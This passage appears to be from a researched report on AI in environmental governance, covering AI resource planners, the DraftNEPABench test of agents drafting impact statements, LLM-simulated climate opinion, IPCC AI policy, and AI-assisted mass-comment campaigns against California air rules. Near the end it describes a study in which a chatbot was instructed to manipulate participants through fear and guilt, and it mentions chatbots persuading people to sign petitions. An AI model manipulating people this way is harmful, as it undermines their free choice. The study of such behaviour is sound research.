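Koster's planner had exact counts of the flowers in the field and of what each player had returned, and players could pick only the flowers it allowed. A fishery manager has to estimate the stock, and some boats will land fish without reporting them. If a false reading of the pool can switch the planner from a generous policy to a harsh one, a bad stock estimate could do the same in a fishery.

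Slow regrowth is another problem. If a resource grows by a fraction r each round, its users can sustainably take r / (1 + r) of it. For the flowers, that was 29%. At 2% growth, it is just under 2%, so the temptation to take more would be much stronger. The Ogallala refills so slowly that Circle of Blue describes it as essentially finite. In simulations with slower growth or a smaller pool, the planner and the fixed rules all did worse, by about the same amount.

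A well mostly lowers the water under its neighbours, so an aquifer also isn't a single pool that everyone shares equally. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated many small, overlapping pools. Equal sharing again led to collapse, and proportional sharing kept only about half of the users contributing. A trained planner raised that share to nearly 100%, with inequality of about 0.3. The researchers simplified the planner's policy into rules that protect poorly connected users from running out and stop the best-connected ones from accumulating too much. But the simulated users were programs that copied successful neighbours by a fixed formula, so the study is weak evidence of how farmers would react.

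A program that only suggested how much to take would be easier to introduce than one that controls the supply, but it might not achieve much. In an experiment reported in *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025), a default that favoured restraint reduced extraction only temporarily, while a default that favoured heavy use increased it for longer.

*Playing nice in the sandbox*, a laboratory study of shared resources, recommends testing findings like its own first in experiments with people in real-life settings and then in large randomised trials. Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that research on AI planners was largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that the researchers involved did not consider these mechanisms ready for real use. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where mistakes would be safe, such as in auctions and amusement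 park queues.

A community could use the simulations sooner than the planner. Before the Kansas farmers voted on another five-year limit, for example, they could test several versions on simulated irrigators, see which ones tended to drain the aquifer or push people out, and argue about the results. They would still need good data on how irrigators behave, but a bad prediction would do less harm if farmers discussed it at a meeting than if a program used it to control the pumps.

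## AI in environmental assessments and rule-making

Before a government licenses a power station or tightens a pollution limit, it usually has to explain its reasons in writing. AI can help with nearly every part of that writing. An official still makes the decision, but often relies on a document that someone else drafted, so using AI to draft it can influence the decision.

### From proposal to decision

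In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues describe the main parts of such a statement and test how well AI can write them.

Suppose a company applies to build a gas power station on federal land. The agency first states the project's purpose and why it is needed. It then picks the alternatives it will study, which include doing nothing. Next, it describes current conditions at the site, including wildlife, water, historic remains and local jobs, and estimates how each alternative would change them. Members of the public then comment on a draft, the agency publishes a final statement, and an official decides. The law requires the agency to study the harm but not to choose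 the least harmful option.

| Stage | What AI can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | Search past statements for similar projects | Old options crowd out new ones |
| Present environment | Draft a description from surveys and reports | Facts end up attached to the wrong place |
| Consequences | Draft the section and compare alternatives | The comparison misses combined effects |
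| Public comments | Sort and summarise them, draft replies | An important objection disappears |

Comparing alternatives may be the riskiest of these uses, because models averaged only 33.8% when UNESCO's researchers asked them how pairs of climate policies combine.

### How a draft narrows the choice

An alternative normally has to achieve the stated purpose to be included in the statement, so the wording of that purpose largely determines which alternatives are considered. Here are two ways to describe the same hypothetical power station.

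| Option | Purpose: "build a 300 MW gas power station" | Purpose: "supply 300 MW more on winter evenings" |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power station on the proposed site | Studied | Studied |
| Gas power station on another site | Studied | Studied |
| Batteries charged at quieter times | Left out | Studied |
| Paying firms to use less at busy times | Left out | Studied |
| Doing nothing | Studied | Studied |

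Even if every sentence in the first version is accurate, the official who reads it can choose only between two gas power stations and building nothing. The householder with the broken boiler has the same problem if they ask "which boiler should I buy?" instead of "how should I heat the house?", because the first question rules out a heat pump.

The description of the site similarly limits which harms the assessment can cover. If it omits a spring that supplies a nearby village, the next section will not assess harm to that spring. Someone can add the spring later, but only if they know about it and notice that it is missing.

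Agency staff or their contractors have written most environmental impact statements until now. Acharya and colleagues expect more agencies to accept documents prepared by the project's sponsor. A gas company with a good drafting tool could then describe the project's purpose skilfully and in its own favour.

### Drafting 102 sections

The first test of LLMs on impact statements, *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), covered only questions about finished documents, such as which alternatives a statement discussed. Acharya and colleagues, at OpenAI and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, instead asked AI systems to write sections of the statements.

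Nineteen experts with experience of drafting statements turned 102 passages from published statements into tasks. The statements came from 19 agencies, 18 of them federal and one from the state of Hawaii. Each task had a short project description, a list of source documents, detailed instructions and a marking scheme. One task was to write five paragraphs on land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including how much of its night-time lighting the public can see. The published passages, which averaged about 1,270 words, served as model answers.

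The drafters were coding agents, AI systems for programmers, which can open files, search the web and revise their own work. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. For comparison, they also had the plain models behind these agents write a draft from relevant extracts of the sources, which the researchers supplied.

Each system wrote every section five times. Three LLMs scored each draft from 1 to 5, where 2 means incomplete or containing several factual errors, 3 means partly correct, and 5 means fully correct and complete. These scores are averages across the three LLMs.

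| Drafter | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5, the best plain model | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |

The agents scored much higher than the plain models, mostly on accuracy and structure; clarity varied much less. GPT-5 without an agent scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy, so a draft can read very well and still contain several factual errors.

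The experts marked 25 of the tasks themselves. For each agent, they saw only the draft that the LLM judges had scored highest, so their marks probably overstate the quality of a typical draft. They gave Claude Code 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19. The human and automated rankings agree only on first place, with the other two agents swapped, although Acharya and colleagues call the rankings consistent. An LLM judge's mark differed from the expert's by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points, more than the overall gap between Claude Code and Codex CLI.

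The experts repeatedly found mistakes such as vague facts, misplaced figures and faulty citations. Gemini CLI often used generic language that could describe any project. Codex CLI was inconsistent, and some of its drafts would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch. Claude Code occasionally matched or beat the published text but tended to write too much, which is a problem when statements have page limits.

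The agents scored at least as well on sections that experts expected to take a person more effort as they did on the others. The researchers suggest that the higher-effort tasks may have been more clearly structured. But when the experts read the drafts, they found simple descriptive sections, such as those on air quality, the most reliably usable. Sections that needed several sources or some judgement varied more. Newer models have come out since the tests, so today's agents may well do better.

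### OpenAI's part and the time saved

OpenAI helped PNNL design the test, employs one of the paper's co-authors, sells one of the agents and made one of the judges. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to have affected the result, since all three judges ranked Anthropic's agent first.

The claims about time are weaker. OpenAI (2026) reports the experts' estimate that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time, but doesn't explain how they reached it. OpenAI also expects the average approval time for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks, which would require far more than a 15% saving. If drafting took up half of a two-year review, saving 15% of it would shorten the review by less than two months. Field surveys, consultation and disagreements between agencies would take as long as before.

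### What a high mark leaves open

The marking scheme compares a draft with the published statement. If that statement left out the best alternative, a draft that also leaves it out can get full marks. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria also don't fully capture whether a draft would survive a legal challenge.

Few of the tasks involve the parts of a statement that most shape the decision. Of the 102 tasks, only one was to write a section on alternatives, three were on purpose and need, and three were on measures to reduce harm. The researchers included few of these tasks because such sections depend heavily on what the agency and the applicant provide. This makes sense for a drafting test, but the scores therefore mostly measure how well an agent can describe a place and a project that someone has already defined.

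The agents also had the right documents. OpenAI says models may not point out that sources are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date unless told to, and an official can't write that instruction in advance for every gap.

To find out whether AI improves decisions, researchers could give two groups of officials the same proposal, one with an AI draft and one without. They could then compare which alternatives each group studied, which harms it found and what it chose. This would be slower and more expensive than grading the AI drafts, but it would measure AI's effect on the decisions themselves.

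### What agencies use now

DraftNEPABench is a test, not a tool that agencies use to write statements. It is part of PermitAI, a PNNL project that began as a pilot for the US energy department. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes SearchNEPA, a PermitAI tool that lets federal reviewers ask plain-language questions about more than 140,000 documents from over 50 years of reviews. PermitAI also includes the tools CommentNEPA and EngageNEPA.

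Searching old statements is probably the safest of these uses, because a reviewer can open the document and check it. But relying on past statements can still make officials more conservative. A search for alternatives to a gas power station will return what agencies considered in past decades, when large batteries were rarely an option. The chatbots in the Waterloo audit already favoured existing policies, and combining such a model with 50 years of precedent could strengthen that bias.

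The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 edition has 82 entries, including planned, pilot and retired projects. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) calls practical adoption "much more aspirational than real". Many of the current uses are routine, such as scheduling meetings or comparing documents. The EPA classes only one working system as high-impact, a model that helps decide which producers of hazardous waste to inspect first.

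Some uses outside the high-impact class deserve more attention. One regional office is testing generative AI that summarises public comments and drafts replies. The EPA doesn't treat this as high-impact because the output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. That standard seems too narrow. If a summary omits a rancher's report that a creek runs dry in August, the official never weighs it, and the written reasons won't show the omission. Another system, already in use, ranks scientific papers for reviews of air quality standards. A paper near the bottom of the list may get little attention, however good it is.

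*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least seven federal agencies were using AI to analyse public comments by 2024. The Department of the Interior's tool processes millions of comments submitted under NEPA. Officials could not read that many closely, especially when campaigns send them in bulk, so without AI they might have to summarise them in a hurry.

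### A simulated public

An agency could also skip the comments and use a model to estimate what people think. Some researchers already use LLMs to imitate survey respondents because it is much faster and cheaper than interviewing people. Kim and colleagues tested how well this works for opinions on climate change.

Researchers gave each of six AI models descriptions of 978 Americans who had answered a national climate survey in December 2024. A typical prompt began "You are a 40 year old White, non-Hispanic male" and went on to education, income, politics, region and religion. Each model then answered 20 questions as that person, such as how worried they were about global warming.

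The models' answers varied 27.9% less than the real ones. The models tended to overstate concern about the climate in groups that had little and understate it in groups that were very concerned. Very conservative people were an exception, since the models made them seem even less concerned than they were.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model predicts people's answers from their profiles. Suppose ten people have the same age, income and politics, and five rate their worry at 4 while the other five rate it at 2. A model given only their profile does best, on average, by predicting 3 for all of them. The average is right, but the predictions hide the disagreement. An agency that wanted to know how many people oppose a wind farm would get a useless answer from such a model, even though the average was right.

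The models also got the averages of some groups wrong. They predicted that women would be more concerned about the climate than men. This was true of the White and Hispanic people in the survey, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. Checking the results only by gender or only by race would have missed this error.

The largest error was for very conservative Black men, whose concern the models underestimated by about 19 points out of 100. The exact figure means little, because the survey included only 105 Black respondents and probably no more than about ten of them were in this group. Four of the six models were also small open models, much weaker than the leading chatbots. But all six, including GPT-5, underestimated women's concern relative to men's. Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern and GPT-5 underestimated it, so an agency's estimate of conservative opinion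 would depend on which model it used.

Kim and colleagues worry that AI summaries of real comments will flatten differences of opinion in the same way. This is plausible, but they tested imitation, not summarising, and a model given the actual comments has much more information to work from.

Even a perfect simulation of residents would be a poor substitute for consulting them. A simulation can't reveal that a particular field floods every spring unless someone has already written it down. People affected by a decision also have a claim to be heard, and simulating their views doesn't satisfy that claim. Simulations might still help an agency find confusing questions in a survey before sending it to real people.

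### The IPCC's unwritten rules

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, faces similar choices on an international scale. Its last full assessment had more than 700 selected authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) identifies three jobs that AI could do: finding relevant papers, drafting a synthesis of them, and answering readers' questions about the finished report.

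There is a strong case for using AI in the assessment, which covers tens of thousands of papers, a number that keeps growing. AI could also make the work fairer. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which people who aren't native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them, so a ban on AI would most disadvantage authors in this group.

The case against using LLMs to write climate assessments concerns trust as well as accuracy. Governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it difficult for them to dispute the science later in climate negotiations. An LLM could write a summary in minutes, but no government would have agreed to it. Hundreds of authors also reach a shared view by arguing over the evidence, and they might argue less if they started from a finished draft.

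Buck and colleagues set out four scenarios, which differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does alone. In one, people see AI as more balanced than human experts. Groups with an agenda then publish rival assessments based on the same papers, and readers choose the version they like. In another, the public turns against AI, and critics use any trace of AI in an assessment to discredit it. A rule on AI use that looks sensible in 2027 could therefore look foolish by 2029, which is a good argument for a cautious policy that is easy to revise.

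Chatbots already interpret IPCC reports for readers, whatever the panel decides. Two officials who ask the same question about melting permafrost may get slightly different answers. An official IPCC chatbot with its randomness turned down would be more consistent, but as Buck and colleagues point out, it could then give everyone the same wrong answer.

The panel has started to discuss the question. The IPCC (2026) arranged two workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026 to advise its leaders and authors, and the agenda for methods of assessment included AI techniques. But a comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of member governments, who can't agree on much simpler matters. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records that they postponed a review of the panel's procedures to future sessions. A later session in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable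 or a budget for the next assessment, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, while the authors carried on drafting. The authors may therefore finish whole chapters before governments agree on how AI should be used in them.

Searching and translating seem the best first uses of AI, because an author can check a paper or a translated paragraph against the original. Judging how confident scientists are in a finding is a less suitable first use, especially since models in earlier tests overstated climate impacts compared with the IPCC's report.

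### Can a reviewer catch the mistakes?

Developers and agencies usually answer concerns about AI drafts by promising that a person will check them. How well this works depends largely on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a draft section contains 40 factual claims and checking each one against its source takes five minutes. A full check would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the PNNL test, Codex CLI drafted a section in under eight minutes, so it could draft about 26 sections in the time a reviewer needed to check one.

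A reviewer with only an hour can check 12 of the claims. If they pick the claims at random and recognise every error they look at, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one error but only about a 0.5% chance of finding all four. A quick check is therefore likely to show that a draft is unreliable but very unlikely to catch everything that needs correcting. If the check finds errors, the agency should send the draft back rather than correct only those errors and publish the rest.

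Few trials seem to have measured how well officials check AI drafts under a deadline, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy in the PNNL test, and people in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments were bad at spotting false claims. Subject experts should do better than the public, but those in the PNNL test had marking schemes they had written themselves and a published answer to compare with, neither of which an official has for a new project.

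Checking claims one by one also can't reveal an alternative the draft never mentions. The simplest protection is for officials to list the alternatives and likely harms before they open the draft, then compare their list with it. This takes an hour or two and doesn't depend on how good the model is.

American agencies have a legal reason to take such precautions. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to give a reasoned explanation for their rules, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks one. If a court asks why the EPA rejected a cheaper alternative, the agency can't defend itself by saying that the draft didn't mention it. National Law Review expects challenges over whether AI-assisted decisions meet this standard and whether a "human in the loop" counts as meaningful oversight. Legal scholars are also debating how much agencies must disclose about the algorithms they rely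 on.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, calls the human in the loop "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". She would rather have people run the process and use algorithms within it than have algorithms run it with a person added. In an impact statement, that could mean officials write the purpose and choose the alternatives themselves, then use AI to describe the site and to look for anything they have missed.

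## AI-assisted campaigns aimed at regulators

Campaigners can use AI to write public comments, which agencies also use AI to read. In the best-documented environmental case, air regulators in Southern California voted down proposed rules on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. All the emails were sent through a platform that advertises its AI. It is still unclear whether AI wrote the emails and how many of the named senders had agreed to them.

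### The rules and the campaign

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing two rules, one for gas furnaces and one for gas water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise heat pumps' share of heater sales to 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, which they would probably have passed on to buyers. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs.

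Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran a campaign against the rules. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for organising mass messages to officials.

Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their work in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its database and generated over 20,000 messages, or about four for every 100 people. When the district amended the rules halfway through, the campaign started again and produced three times as many emails as before. Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. Such a guarantee gives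 a company a reason to make sending messages as easy as possible, and perhaps to be careless about consent.

On 6 June 2025 the district's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. The emails attracted little public attention until February 2026, when the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced them to CiviClick through public records.

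### Who sent the emails

The district was also suspicious. Takemura reports that its staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it.

That is enough to suggest a problem but not to measure its size. If all 167 people who didn't reply had sent the emails in their names, the share of false emails in the sample would be under 2%. If none of them had, it would be nearly 99%. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board, wrote in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that a majority of respondents denied sending the comments. This is true, but the majority was only three people, which readers would probably not guess.

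Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that the three might have forgotten, which is possible if the district asked them months later. Klink maintains that the emails came from real voters. Clevinger would not explain how CiviClick had found or contacted them, citing confidentiality agreements. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid.

One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. This suggests that nobody read the email carefully, though a real supporter could also have clicked "send" without reading it. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names, which may just be how the platform delivers its mail.

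### What the AI did

After the investigation came out, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said other campaigns were using the company's AI writing tool, and that CiviClick's software also uses AI for tasks such as helping clients describe their campaign pages. In the sponsored article, he had credited part of the victory to sending personalised messages instead of form letters. Those messages could have come from AI, templates or the senders themselves.

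Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district checked the emails' language patterns and metadata but did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of CiviClick's denial. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, though an investigator with access to the company's records probably could.

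Much of the coverage is more certain than this. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* republished an early version of the Los Angeles Times story, from before the denial, under a headline that states as fact that AI wrote the comments and that they influenced the vote. Four months later, a coalition of Californian local governments still wrote that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails and that "many" people had denied knowing about them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for state legislators, quotes the coalition without correcting either claim.

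### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item. Klink says CiviClick was decisive, but consultants have an interest in taking credit for a win.

Board members also had other reasons to vote no. Janet Nguyen, a board member, said the rules would penalise people unnecessarily by raising the cost of household appliances. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Government Technology reports that the US Attorney, Bill Essayli, had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many opponents worried about the cost of rewiring their homes or the strain on the power grid.

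South Coast AQMD's own website lists letters from cities, heater manufacturers, health charities and environmental groups, along with batches totalling about 850 letters against the rules and 24 in favour. These are only a small part of the 20,000, but they show that the board had heard from many identifiable organisations.

The board voted seven to five, so one changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the result. A small influence could therefore have decided the outcome, but nobody can tell whether the emails did, because there is no vote by the same board without the emails to compare it with.

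### How emails come to stand for public opinion

A traditional form-letter campaign is easy to recognise. If 5,000 emails contain the same three paragraphs, an official can read one, note that 5,000 people signed it, and judge how much effort that took. Varied wording removes this clue. Consider two invented messages:

- "Please reject the rules because a new furnace would cost more."
- "Our family can't afford a higher price for heating, so vote no."

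They make the same argument but share only the word "a", so software that looks for repeated wording would treat them as unrelated. A person could write a few dozen such versions in an afternoon, while an LLM could write thousands, each with a different tone and family.

Software that compares meanings could still group the two messages under "cost", but the grouping would not show whether they came from one campaign or from two people who had each thought of furnace prices independently.

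Officials may then treat the number of messages as a measure of public opinion. Even if every South Coast email was genuine and came from a different resident, the senders would make up only about 0.12% of the district's population. A group this small, drawn from people a campaign chose to contact, can show that an objection exists but not how common it is.

Christopher Cabaldon, a state senator, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on people making some effort to show their opinion, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. A handwritten letter about boilers suggests that the writer cares a good deal about the issue. If software writes the letter and the sender only clicks, officials learn much less about how strongly that person feels.

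Comments are also difficult to verify. When the South Coast staff became suspicious, they had to write to people one by one. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, points out that Californians may comment at local public meetings anonymously or under an alias, so an agency can't simply demand identification from everyone.

### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

Reports from elsewhere describe similar campaigns, but the evidence about AI and about false identities varies.

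| Place | What the messages supported | AI's part | Evidence of false identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | Rejecting rules on gas heaters | Platform offers AI, but its chief executive says AI did not write these emails | Three denials among five replies |
| Bay Area | Opposition to air pollution rules | Platform advertises AI, but its role in the messages is unproven | At least ten denials |
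| Forsyth County, North Carolina | Expanding a gas pipeline | Same platform as South Coast, with near-identical messages | Two officials heard denials from constituents |
| Ohio | Opposition to clean energy | None mentioned | Comments that appear to be fake |

Perhaps the strongest evidence of people's names being used without their consent comes from the Bay Area. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), a Sierra Club press release, cites a San Francisco Chronicle investigation into emails sent to the Bay Area Air District's board. The newspaper confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said of his letter, "This was forged." Nichols puts the total at dozens of comments, so ten would be a substantial share.

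The Common Sense Coalition sent the Bay Area emails through a platform called Speak4. The coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, according to the Sierra Club (2026). Membership doesn't prove that either oil company paid for the emails or knew about them.

Forsyth County commissioners in North Carolina received hundreds of near-identical emails supporting a plan to lay 24 miles of new gas pipe, according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*. Two commissioners replied to some of the apparent senders, who said they hadn't sent anything. The repetition helped expose the campaign, which, as the headline suggests, backfired. The similarity is weak evidence that AI wrote the emails, since a person could have copied and pasted the text.

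The Ohio case may not involve AI. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) summarises reporting on comments attributed to people who hadn't authorised them or didn't exist, and says that regulators have done little about it. Forged support long predates chatbots, and an agency that looked only for AI would miss forgeries written by people.

### Calls for an investigation and a new law

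In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign. CleanTechnica reports that 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request about both Californian campaigns on 18 March. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, according to Takemura, and none seems to have been publicly announced since.

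Legislators moved faster, and Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on 18 February, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records a 74–0 vote in the Assembly and a final 37–0 vote in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Most Californian bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), so this one should apply from the start of 2027.

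The law does three main things:

- It states that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings, rule-making and environmental review.
- It bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.
- It lets people use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.

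The ban is the most useful part, but it would not clearly have covered the South Coast emails. If Clevinger is right that AI didn't write them, the campaign would have broken this law only if it used AI in some other way to forge the senders' names. The ban also sets no penalty of its own. According to the committee's analysis, no agency treated AI as a person anyway, so it is not entirely clear what effect changing the definition will have.

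The law also lets agencies check for AI using detection tools that an earlier act requires developers to provide. According to the committee, that act covers tools that recognise AI-made images, audio and video. Emails are text, so these tools seem unlikely to help with the problem that prompted the law.

An older Californian law bans bots that mislead people to sell something or influence a vote in an election, but it doesn't cover bots used to influence a vote by a regulatory board.

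### Helping people write and inventing supporters

Using AI to write a comment is not dishonest in itself. Someone who opposes a gas power station may know why but struggle to explain it in a form that officials will use. According to the committee's analysis, AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The analysis also describes Objector, a British service that scans a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them and drafts a letter. Wealthier objectors can already pay a consultant to do this work. A couple from Kent designed Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home.

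Inventing a supporter, or using a real person's name without permission, is different because it gives officials false information about who holds an opinion. Even if the rest of the message is accurate and the real person agrees with it, they didn't choose to say it.

Many campaigns fall between these cases. Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025) gives two accounts of how people in North Carolina consented to emails sent in their names. In one, people sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft. In the other, an employee of Williams, the company behind the campaign, told the county board that people had opted in as supporters of energy infrastructure, but would not confirm that each of them had agreed to the message sent in their name. Opting in to support "reliable energy" does not amount to endorsing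 a specific 24-mile pipeline months later.

AI may also make forgery unnecessary. In the British petition experiments, chatbots persuaded real people to sign, so a well-funded campaign could recruit supporters who would confirm their messages if an agency asked. The signatures would be genuine, but officials would still not know how common the opinion was among people the campaign had not approached.

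Any side can use these tools. The four reported campaigns all favoured fossil fuels, but that may partly reflect who has been looking for such campaigns, since the Sierra Club and its allies have publicised several of them. An environmental group could just as easily send 20,000 AI-written emails in favour of heat pumps. Oakland Privacy notes that advocates already send agencies thousands or even millions of emails, and that these may be legitimate.

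### Checking comments without driving people away

Verifying a sample of senders is a sensible start. The South Coast sample of 172 people was large enough. If everyone had replied and 60% had denied sending an email, the margin of error would have been about seven percentage points either way. The problem was the low response rate, and writing to 2,000 people would not have solved it if 97% of them had also not replied. People who reply may also differ from those who don't, since someone whose name was misused has more reason to answer than someone who sent an email and forgot about it. Telephoning a smaller group several times would probably give a better estimate.

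An agency could instead ask everyone to confirm their comment by clicking an emailed link as soon as they submit it. In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 genuine comments and 1,000 false ones submitted in other people's names. If 70% of the genuine senders click the link, but only 5% of the people whose names were used do, the agency would keep 700 genuine comments and 50 false ones. The false share would fall from half to about 7%, but the agency would lose 300 genuine comments. Any extra step will lose some genuine comments, and the losses are likely to be highest among people who are short of time or confidence online. A forger who controls the email addresses could also confirm every false comment.

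The South Coast district has considered a secure comment portal and a check that each sender is human. Planning experts interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a small detail such as a postcode, because heavier checks and the fear of data leaks can discourage people from commenting. A postcode would help an agency discount comments from outside its area, but would not stop a campaign with a good database, which presumably already includes postcodes.

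Residents can do some of the checking themselves. The website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets people search for their names among the South Coast comments. This costs the agency nothing, but it only reaches people who think to look, and it also makes the names of genuine commenters easier to search.

Letting officials decide which comments look artificial would be riskier. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed SB 1159, fears that an agency could declare someone an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Fluent, slightly generic prose is poor grounds for excluding a comment, especially when the law allows people to use AI for their own comments. Plummer told Planning Magazine that all comments become less credible as agencies receive more AI comments.

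Agencies can avoid much of this by weighing arguments instead of counting messages. The claim that a fee would make heaters unaffordable deserves an answer whether one person makes it or 20,000 do, and the district can check it against appliance prices. The sender's identity matters more for personal testimony, such as a British pensioner's account of a £3,000 rewiring bill, because AI can invent more moving stories than officials can check. Genuine participants would also lose influence, since joining a large campaign would no longer add much weight to its case.

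Elected board members will still want to know how many people agree, and with good reason. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents could estimate the share to within about three percentage points, which no number of unsolicited emails can do. The survey would cost money and take a few weeks, but the South Coast rules had already been in preparation for nearly two years.

Campaign platforms could also help verify comments. An agency could require any company that submits comments in bulk to name its client and keep a record of what each commenter saw and approved. An independent auditor could then check a few hundred comments without publishing anyone's details. Client confidentiality need not prevent CiviClick from offering such an audit of the South Coast emails now.

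## How to measure the influence

An output audit shows what a model recommends, a randomised trial shows whether its advice changes people's choices, and field monitoring shows whether purchases or energy use change too. Researchers can give AI advice to some households and not to others, then compare what they buy, but they can't rerun the South Coast vote without the emails.

### Auditing the answers

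An output audit is the cheapest of these tests because software simulates the users. To audit heating advice, researchers could describe 200 invented households to a chatbot, ask what each should install, then change one detail at a time and ask again.

Reversing the options, as the Waterloo researchers did with the turbine pause, shows whether the chatbot favours the status quo. Varying the persona shows whether its advice depends on who seems to be giving or receiving it. Kunkel and colleagues tried both "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO", because companies can assign a model a role and users often reveal their own, sometimes unintentionally through saved settings or the chatbot's memory. Repeatedly disagreeing with the chatbot, as in UNESCO's test, shows which correct answers it abandons under pressure.

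Answers also vary by chance. Kunkel and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and found that raising the setting to 0.1 made answers vary by about 5% on average. Consumer chatbots usually use a higher setting, so an auditor should ask each question perhaps 20 times and compare how often each heating system comes first.

The same researchers dropped three models whose answers depended on the order of the multiple-choice options. That was reasonable in a study of attitudes, but an audit of advice should keep such models because sensitivity to order is an important fault in an adviser. For example, a chatbot might recommend a gas boiler only when the householder mentions gas first.

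An audit can't show whether anyone follows the advice, or even whether a manipulative answer works better than an honest one.

### Trials with people

The largest test of manipulation by a chatbot, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), shows why researchers need human subjects. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group read static information cards. A second talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. A third talked to a version with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

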